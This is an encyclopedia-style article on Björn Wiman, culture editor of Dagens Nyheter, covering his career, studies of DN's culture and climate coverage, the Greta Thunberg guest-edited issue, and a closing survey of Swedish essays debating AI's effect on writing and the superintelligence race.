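# Björn Wiman, culture editor of Dagens Nyheter: career, climate writing and criticism of technology

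## Wiman's career and the job of culture editor

Björn Wiman is a Swedish journalist who became culture editor of the Stockholm daily Dagens Nyheter (DN) in 2010. He came from the tabloid Expressen, where he had worked for ten years and run the culture pages. He also writes essays about the climate crisis. It is unclear whether he still held the DN post in late 2026.

Dagens Nyheter dates from 1864, belongs to the Bonnier media group and has an independent liberal editorial line. In an undated job advertisement, the paper calls itself Sweden's largest morning paper, with 420,000 subscribers and two million readers a week.

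### What a culture editor does

The culture section of a Swedish newspaper publishes reviews of books, films, plays, concerts and exhibitions, along with essays, reporting, signed opinion columns (*krönikor*) and *kulturdebatt*, opinion articles that are often by outside writers. The *kulturchef*, or culture editor, heads the section and often writes for it too. Wiman gives his own opinions in his columns, but a debate article in DN Kultur, Dagens Nyheter's culture section, gives only the opinion of whoever signed it.

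Culture editors disagree about what the culture section is for. Lukic and Olsson (2020) gathered statements from several of them in *Finns det plats för kultur på kultursidan?* ("Is there room for culture on the culture page?"), a study published in the centre-right journal Svensk Tidskrift. The study starts from the familiar complaint that culture pages have become an overflow for the leader page, where a newspaper argues its political line.

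Björn Werner of Göteborgs-Posten, the Gothenburg daily, wanted a refuge for free and wide-ranging thought at a time of easy explanations, and felt a duty to the city's galleries, stages and clubs. Karin Pettersson, who had earlier run the editorial page at the tabloid Aftonbladet, wanted its culture pages to be a home for left-wing debate on equality, the climate, economics and technology. Lisa Irenius of the daily Svenska Dagbladet praised her paper's daily essay, which gives researchers and other independent writers room to reason.

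### From Expressen to DN

In an interview when he took the DN job in 2010, Wiman said he had no detailed plan. He preferred to talk about what he had already done, making culture pages that he wanted to read himself. He thought an editor's temperament should run through the pages, and he intended to be "a strong editor". He wanted to keep making a "classic" culture page, combine tradition with innovation, and make the material "sing".

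Wiman said that DN and Expressen both had ingrained *kulturradikal* traditions, a Scandinavian current of secular, reform-minded criticism that goes back to the late nineteenth century. He added that DN's tradition might benefit from some opposition now and then.

Karin Olsson succeeded him at Expressen. In an interview the same year, she said she wanted pages that were playful, smart and at the front of public debate, with voices from the right, the left and elsewhere. She thought it dangerous for a culture page to lean politically. Lukic and Olsson read all these statements as evidence that editors want less separation between the culture page and the leader page. That reading is fair for Pettersson but strained for Wiman, who talked about temperament and style, apart from his remark about *kulturradikal* traditions.

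When Wiman arrived, DN's editor-in-chief was Gunilla Herlitz, who had taken over in autumn 2009. The press release *Peter Wolodarski recommended as new editor-in-chief for Dagens Nyheter* names Wolodarski, who had become political editor in 2009, as her proposed successor from March 2013. Wiman stayed on after that change, and in January 2020 Lukic and Olsson still counted him among the country's leading culture editors. This chronology lacks reliable details of his education, first jobs, books, prizes and predecessor at DN.

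### DN Kultur in 2019

DN's culture pages had by then attracted some mockery. Lukic and Olsson retell a 2016 newspaper parody whose writer "discovered" that references to the Dead Sea Scrolls in DN had fallen sharply since 1956 and pictured the section as a smug, Twitter-addicted stenographer of the present. The parody mocked the critics as much as DN, but counting references could show whether the section had in fact become more focused on the present.

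Lukic and Olsson collected the texts in the culture sections of eleven newspapers during two fortnights of 2019, one in May and June and one in November, and counted them by subject. They classed literature, music, theatre, film, television, art and architecture as the traditional core of culture. They treated subjects such as the internet, food, video games and the Swedish Academy, which awards the Nobel Prize in Literature, as borderline, and politics, foreign affairs, migration, feminism, sport and the climate as outside culture.

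| | DN, May–June | All eleven papers, May–June | DN, November | All eleven papers, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 299 | 960 | 371 | 1,018 |
| Traditional culture | 77% | 83% | 80% | 80% |
| Borderline | 5% | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| Outside culture | 18% | 14% | 13% | 12% |

DN's culture section published more than a third of all the texts in the November sample. Expressen, Wiman's old paper, published 30 in the same fortnight. If the proportions were similar in 2010, he had moved to a much larger section.

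DN's mix of subjects is less remarkable. It devoted a slightly larger share of its texts to subjects outside the arts than the average paper did in the spring, during a European election campaign, and the difference was minimal in November. Lukic and Olsson worry that political material crowds out reviewing, so that critics become fewer and less specialised, more plays and books go unreviewed, and readers lose a reason to subscribe. DN is a poor example of this, since its 296 texts on traditional culture in November outnumbered those of the next three papers combined. Still, the totals count an 80-word notice the same as a long essay, and without figures from before 2010 they can't show whether reviewing at DN grew or shrank under Wiman.

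The sorting of articles is also open to dispute. Shortly before the November fortnight, the writers' organisation Swedish PEN gave a prize to Gui Minhai, a Swedish-Chinese publisher, and Sweden was heavily criticised for it. Lukic and Olsson classified the resulting articles as outside culture because they did not discuss his work or his importance as an author, though they conceded that free expression is in many ways the culture page's own cause. Seven of the eight articles appeared in DN. Without those seven, the share of DN's November texts outside culture falls from 13.5 to 11.6 percent.

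Other cases support the critics better. Across the eleven papers, 18 articles dealt with the Austrian writer Peter Handke, whose Nobel Prize that autumn had caused a political row, but only one discussed his literary abilities.

At DN the politics was concentrated in the columns and debate articles. These made up 62 of the 371 texts in November, about a sixth, but 28 of the 50 that fell outside culture. Of the other 34 columns and debate articles, 28 were about the arts and six were borderline. Aftonbladet's opinion pieces were far more political, with 12 of 15 falling outside culture. A reader who knew DN Kultur mainly through its columns and debate articles would have thought the section as a whole more political than it was. Lukic and Olsson chose not to examine whether the arguments leaned left or right.

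Wiman writes about climate himself, and the figures may reflect his influence on DN's coverage. In the spring fortnight DN published 13 of the 20 climate texts in the sample, about twice as many as expected for its size. In November it published 6 of 16, roughly in line with its size. But the figures cover only two fortnights, and they can't show whether the coverage reflected an editor's priorities or the news of the week.

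### New reporters in 2026

Within ten days in September 2026, the trade paper Journalisten announced three new reporters at DN Kultur. The first notice, *Björn af Kleen* (2026), was about DN's New York correspondent, who was returning to Sweden. The second, *Klas Granström* (2026), came two days later and was about a reporter from the trade title Dagens Media who would start on 1 October as an investigative news reporter. The third, *Filippa Kindblom* (2026), was about a former DN reporter returning from an investigative post at the left-wing daily Dagens ETC.

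The three were a foreign correspondent and two reporters who had done investigative work or would do it in their new jobs. None was joining as a critic, and the appointments suggest that DN wanted its culture section to break news as well as comment on it. Journalisten gave no reason for them and included no comment from Wiman.

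## Wiman's writing on the climate crisis

Swedish culture pages are more openly political than those in comparable countries, and their writers treat racism, free speech and climate change as cultural questions. Wiman's climate essays belong to that tradition. This account lacks a reliable source for what he has argued in them, so it covers his newspaper's climate journalism and the dispute that arose when DN made an activist its editor for a day.

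DN had approached the climate through the humanities some years before that. It produced a seven-part series, *The new humanities*, with a division of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The last article, whose title translates as "Our crisis is a crisis of time and trust", appeared on 30 November 2015, as the Paris climate summit opened. It is unclear whether Wiman was involved in the series.

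According to The Local's *Why has the number of climate articles in Swedish media doubled* (2019), climate coverage in the Swedish press then doubled in four years, and the increase followed a summer of record forest fires and a drought that forced farmers to slaughter livestock. DN came third among the newspapers with 157 articles, while the business daily Dagens Industri published 962, a third of the total.

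### The issue that Greta Thunberg edited

Greta Thunberg, whose school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018 grew into the Fridays for Future movement, thought all this coverage missed the point. In a text in DN in September 2020, Thunberg (2020) told journalists, "You think you write about it all the time. But you don't."

Her argument depends on distinguishing the climate from the climate crisis. She wrote that journalists sometimes report the symptoms of a changing climate and call the climate the defining question of the age. But she argued that the crisis is almost entirely a matter of time, so a report that leaves out how little time remains does not describe a crisis. She asked readers to imagine every news story about a race against the clock with the clock removed. She also compared journalists' picture of their own work to a commercial by the energy company Vattenfall,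 in which young people walk among newsbills and television reports about a looming climate catastrophe. She wrote that the world shown in the commercial had never existed.

Article counts can't show whether she was right. *Det miljöjournalistiska arbetet* (Josefsson and Smedberg, 2022), a bachelor thesis on how Swedish newsrooms handle the environment, cites figures from the media-monitoring company Retriever that rank the climate as the most covered subject in Swedish news in 2019 and the second most covered, after the pandemic, in 2020. These figures suggest that the press was not ignoring the subject, but Retriever would also count articles that mention the climate and not deadlines.

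Thunberg also met DN's staff that year. Peter Wolodarski, the editor-in-chief, said this meeting and criticism from readers had led him to invite her to edit the paper (Simonsson, 2020, *Arctic coverage is highlighted as Greta Thunberg guest-edits biggest Swedish daily*). Her issue came out on Sunday 6 December 2020, when she was 17. She had spent a day as guest editor at BBC Radio 4 a year earlier.

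The front page showed a huge crater in Siberia, where the permafrost is thawing, under the headline "These are facts, not opinions". Inside, the paper ran a feature from a Russian village on the Barents Sea where the ice had disappeared. *Greta Thunberg guest-stars as editor of Swedish newspaper* (Camino Gonzalez, 2020) reports that the culture section carried a conversation between Thunberg and the British naturalist David Attenborough, along with a commentary by the novelist Margaret Atwood. In her editorial, Thunberg conceded that it would be crazy to hand the country's largest daily to a minor and "uneducated activist" if there were not an existential crisis that society still ignored.

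Both news reports credit Wolodarski with the invitation, and neither mentions Wiman. The Attenborough and Atwood pieces were culture-section material, but that doesn't show who commissioned them.

### News, opinion and Careborg's objection

Anna Careborg, editor-in-chief of DN's Stockholm rival Svenska Dagbladet, said she would not do the same, because it risked blurring the line between news and opinion journalism. An editor-in-chief, unlike the writer of a debate article, can decide what leads the front page and what reporters cover, and readers usually expect someone with that power not to promote a cause.

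Thunberg said on Twitter that she had used her power in a limited way, Camino Gonzalez reported, but how much she used is uncertain. If DN's own journalists chose and checked the news articles as usual, she was closer to a prominent guest writer than to an editor, and there is less reason for Careborg's worry. DN had also told its readers who was in charge that day, so they knew whose priorities they were seeing.

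The front-page headline was also a defence of sorts, though only a partial one. A newspaper has no duty to balance a report that permafrost is thawing with a denial. But how fast Sweden should cut its emissions, who should pay and whether the economy can keep growing are political questions, and the leader of a protest movement takes a side on them.

The opinion pages carried articles on those questions the same week. FUF's *Climate debate with Greta Thunberg at the helm* (2020), a development organisation's round-up of the Swedish debate, lists an article in DN in which Thunberg argued that only the media could reach people in the time left. In another, Mira Alestig and Robert Höglund of Oxfam called on rich Swedes to cut their emissions by 90 percent. They wrote that the best-paid tenth of Swedes emit 24 times as much per person as the poorer half of the world's population.

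The round-up includes arguments for growth only from other newspapers. Svenska Dagbladet had published the Liberal politician Joar Forssell's case for green growth, as well as a final reply from researchers who thought the environmental goals could not be met if growth continued. The southern daily Sydsvenskan argued in an editorial that the world's poor need growth, provided it is sustainable. The round-up is a short selection, so it can't prove that DN excluded such views. Still, DN had more reason than usual to publish them because it had just given its front page to one side of the argument.

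Wolodarski's explanation tells why he invited Thunberg, but it doesn't answer Careborg.

### How DN's newsroom described its work

A year later, Maria Stengård, who had recently become news editor of DN's climate and science group, came closest to giving an answer. Josefsson and Smedberg interviewed her for their thesis, along with managers at Aftonbladet, Expressen, the commercial channel TV4 and the public broadcasters SVT and Sveriges Radio. They had also planned to include Careborg's paper, Svenska Dagbladet, but could not find anyone there who was available.

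Stengård said that her group judged climate news much as the paper judged other news. It dropped a good deal of material because it lacked staff or the material was not good enough. She linked neutrality to knowledge, since a reporter who knows the earlier research can tell when a new study stands out or looks wrong. The group had eight people, about half of whom almost always worked on the climate. The group also helped colleagues elsewhere at the paper read scientific studies. DN had no special rules for climate journalism, but it had a checklist for science reporting, including how to find the right sources and how a result compares with other research.

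This is a reasonable account of how to report climate science fairly, but it doesn't cover the case of an editor who is also an activist, and Stengård was not replying to Careborg.

She also explained that DN gave the climate no section of its own, unlike sport and culture, because the subject cuts across every field and has to be visible throughout the paper. Jonathan Jeppsson of Aftonbladet made the same point more sharply, warning that a separate section could turn the climate into a side interest. That reasoning also applies to the culture pages, and it is the best argument from DN for printing climate essays beside book reviews.

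Stengård was less of a campaigner than her competitors in one respect. She thought it important to publish what interests readers, because reporting makes no difference if nobody listens. Managers at TV4, Aftonbladet and Expressen all said they would keep covering the climate even when the audience lost interest. TV4 had a target of at least 20 items a month on climate and sustainability. Jeppsson ran Aftonbladet's news and investigations and was also its climate columnist, so the same person handled both news and opinion all year. By comparison, DN's one clearly labelled Sunday edition looks like a modest breach of the line Careborg wanted to protect.

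Her own paper published the most about the climate in 2020, according to Retriever's ranking, and DN came third. A newspaper can evidently cover the subject extensively without handing over the editorship.

Stengård said that readers' interest rose quite a lot after the Thunberg issue, and that many people who had not cared much about the climate suddenly saw that it was serious. The thesis gives no figures for this. It relies on managers' accounts of their own newsrooms, usually from one manager at each, and managers have good reason to describe their work as balanced.

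### What the articles contained

In another bachelor thesis, *Allt går åt helvete och det är politikernas fel* ("Everything is going to hell and it's the politicians' fault"), Edén, Fernandez and Nyblom (2020) analysed climate articles published on the websites of DN, Svenska Dagbladet, Aftonbladet and Expressen from September 2018 to August 2019. They sorted the articles by frame, the angle from which a text presents and interprets a problem. A loss frame emphasises what people stand to lose if emissions continue, and a gain frame emphasises what they would gain by cutting them.

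Structural responsibility was the most common frame, appearing in 54 percent of the articles. It ranked first at every paper except Expressen, where loss was the most common. Only 3.4 percent of the articles criticised the system itself. Academics and other experts were the most common sources, appearing in 27.8 percent of the articles, and climate sceptics were the least common, at 0.4 percent.

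DN differed from its three competitors in using the loss frame least. If campaigning means frightening people, DN did less of it than they did. Fear may not be good campaigning anyway, since Edén and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Spence and Pidgeon in which loss frames made people more afraid but gain frames made them more willing to support action. On the other hand, a paper that wants politicians to act might well write mainly about their responsibility, and DN did that as much as most. But the responsibility frame would also appear in ordinary political reporting, since holding governments to account is part of a journalist's job.

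The near-absence of sceptics is weak evidence of unfairness. Boykoff and Boykoff, whose work the thesis also discusses, argued that leading American newspapers had distorted climate science by presenting both sides, which gave a small minority of researchers far too much space. The Swedish pattern was not new either. Shehata and Hopmann compared Swedish and American coverage of the climate summits in Kyoto in 1997 and on Bali in 2007, and found hardly any articles in either country that presented the science as uncertain.

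People who accept climate science can still object to climate laws because of their economic cost. Shehata and Hopmann found such objections in 7.4 percent of the Swedish articles about Kyoto and 4.3 percent of those about Bali. Those percentages are low, but they date from long before Thunberg's activism and describe the Swedish media in the sample, not DN in particular.

The articles that Edén and colleagues studied also predate her guest issue by more than a year. The thesis can therefore show that DN was not an outlier before the issue, but not whether the issue changed the newspaper's reporting.

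Critics from the business side have focused more narrowly on fairness. Näringslivets Medieinstitut's *Klimatmakthavare i media* (2022) ("Climate power-holders in the media") examined whether a year of coverage of six environmental organisations by DN, SVT and Sveriges Radio was balanced, and whether reporters had ever investigated the organisations critically. The institute argues that such groups hold power because they have an extended right to appeal decisions under Sweden's environmental code and the state partly funds two of the largest. Fridays for Future was one of the six. DN had made that movement's leader its editor for a day, and it is fair to ask whether the paper's reporters then treated the movement as they would any other influential organisation.

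## Technology and AI in Wiman's criticism

It is unclear what Wiman has written about technology or AI, including whether he thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction and whether he connects AI with the climate crisis. DN has published other people's arguments about AI, one of which concerned writing.

### Hellström on trust in the written word

In June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, DN ran a debate article by Thomas Hellström, a professor of computing science at Umeå University. Umeå University's *The rise of AI will diminish our confidence in the written word* presents his starting point. When ChatGPT produces text that appears correct, people tend to see it as intelligent, as if they were reinterpreting the poet Esaias Tegnér's idea that what is clearly said is clearly thought. Tegnér's line is actually that what is obscurely said is obscurely thought, which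 doesn't imply that clear writing always has clear thinking behind it. Hellström was interested in what happens to writers' view of themselves when a computer can do something people had considered uniquely human, and his argument doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is intelligent.

In an abstract on the same theme, Hellström warns that AI could drastically reduce the need for human writing, people's ability to write and the value they place on it. He also expects trust in the written word to fall, because a growing share of text will be AI-generated and possibly wrong.

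That last prediction could hold even if AI made no more mistakes than people do. Readers often take fluent, well-organised prose as a sign that somebody has put work into it, and that sign becomes less reliable once a chatbot can produce such prose in seconds. More accurate AI would therefore solve only part of the problem. But readers might also start to pay more attention to who published a text, and a newspaper that checks its articles could then gain trust even as trust in writing in general fell.

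### Is superintelligence a real threat or publicity?

A week before Hellström's article, Adam Wickberg of KTH argued in *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* (Wickberg, 2023) that only the technology companies profit from the image of a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He described a wave of hype around language models and pointed to OpenAI's stated goal of building artificial general intelligence, AI that can surpass human abilities in various fields. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was promising that it would bring a dramatic increase in prosperity. It is unclear which newspaper's culture pages carried Wickberg's article.

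Wickberg had a point that a company may benefit if investors and customers believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, so its warnings deserve some suspicion. But a warning that benefits a company can also be true. Wickberg was writing about the models of 2023, and AI has become far more capable since then, which makes hype a weaker explanation for the fear than it was then.

It also fails to explain critics who want to stop the companies, such as Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics. *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026), his own translation of an essay he wrote for the Swedish magazine Opulens, placed AI in a year when rising geopolitical tensions, right-wing populism and climate change were already piling up. The essay responded to an article on AI by Nette Wermeld Enström, and according to Opulens, Häggström called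 for forceful intervention to stop the race.

The usual argument for urgency is that AI may soon do AI research as well as the best human developers. A company could then put hundreds of thousands of copies to work, and they might reach superintelligence within months, leaving governments little time to react. Someone who rejects this argument has to show that one of these steps is unlikely, not just point out who profits from the fear. They could argue, for example, that research also needs computing power and slow experiments, which more copies would not supply.

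The writer Patrik Stigsson disagreed with the argument in Häggström's essay that the race had to be stopped. Opulens published his reply on 10 February 2026.

In a second Opulens essay that July, *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, Häggström suggested that the deepest disagreement may be between two views of what makes AI dangerous, rather than between optimists and critics. His dispute with Wickberg's position is a good example, since neither man took the companies' promises at face value. Wickberg thought talk of a hostile superintelligence helped the companies, while Häggström considered their race to build superintelligence the main reason to intervene.
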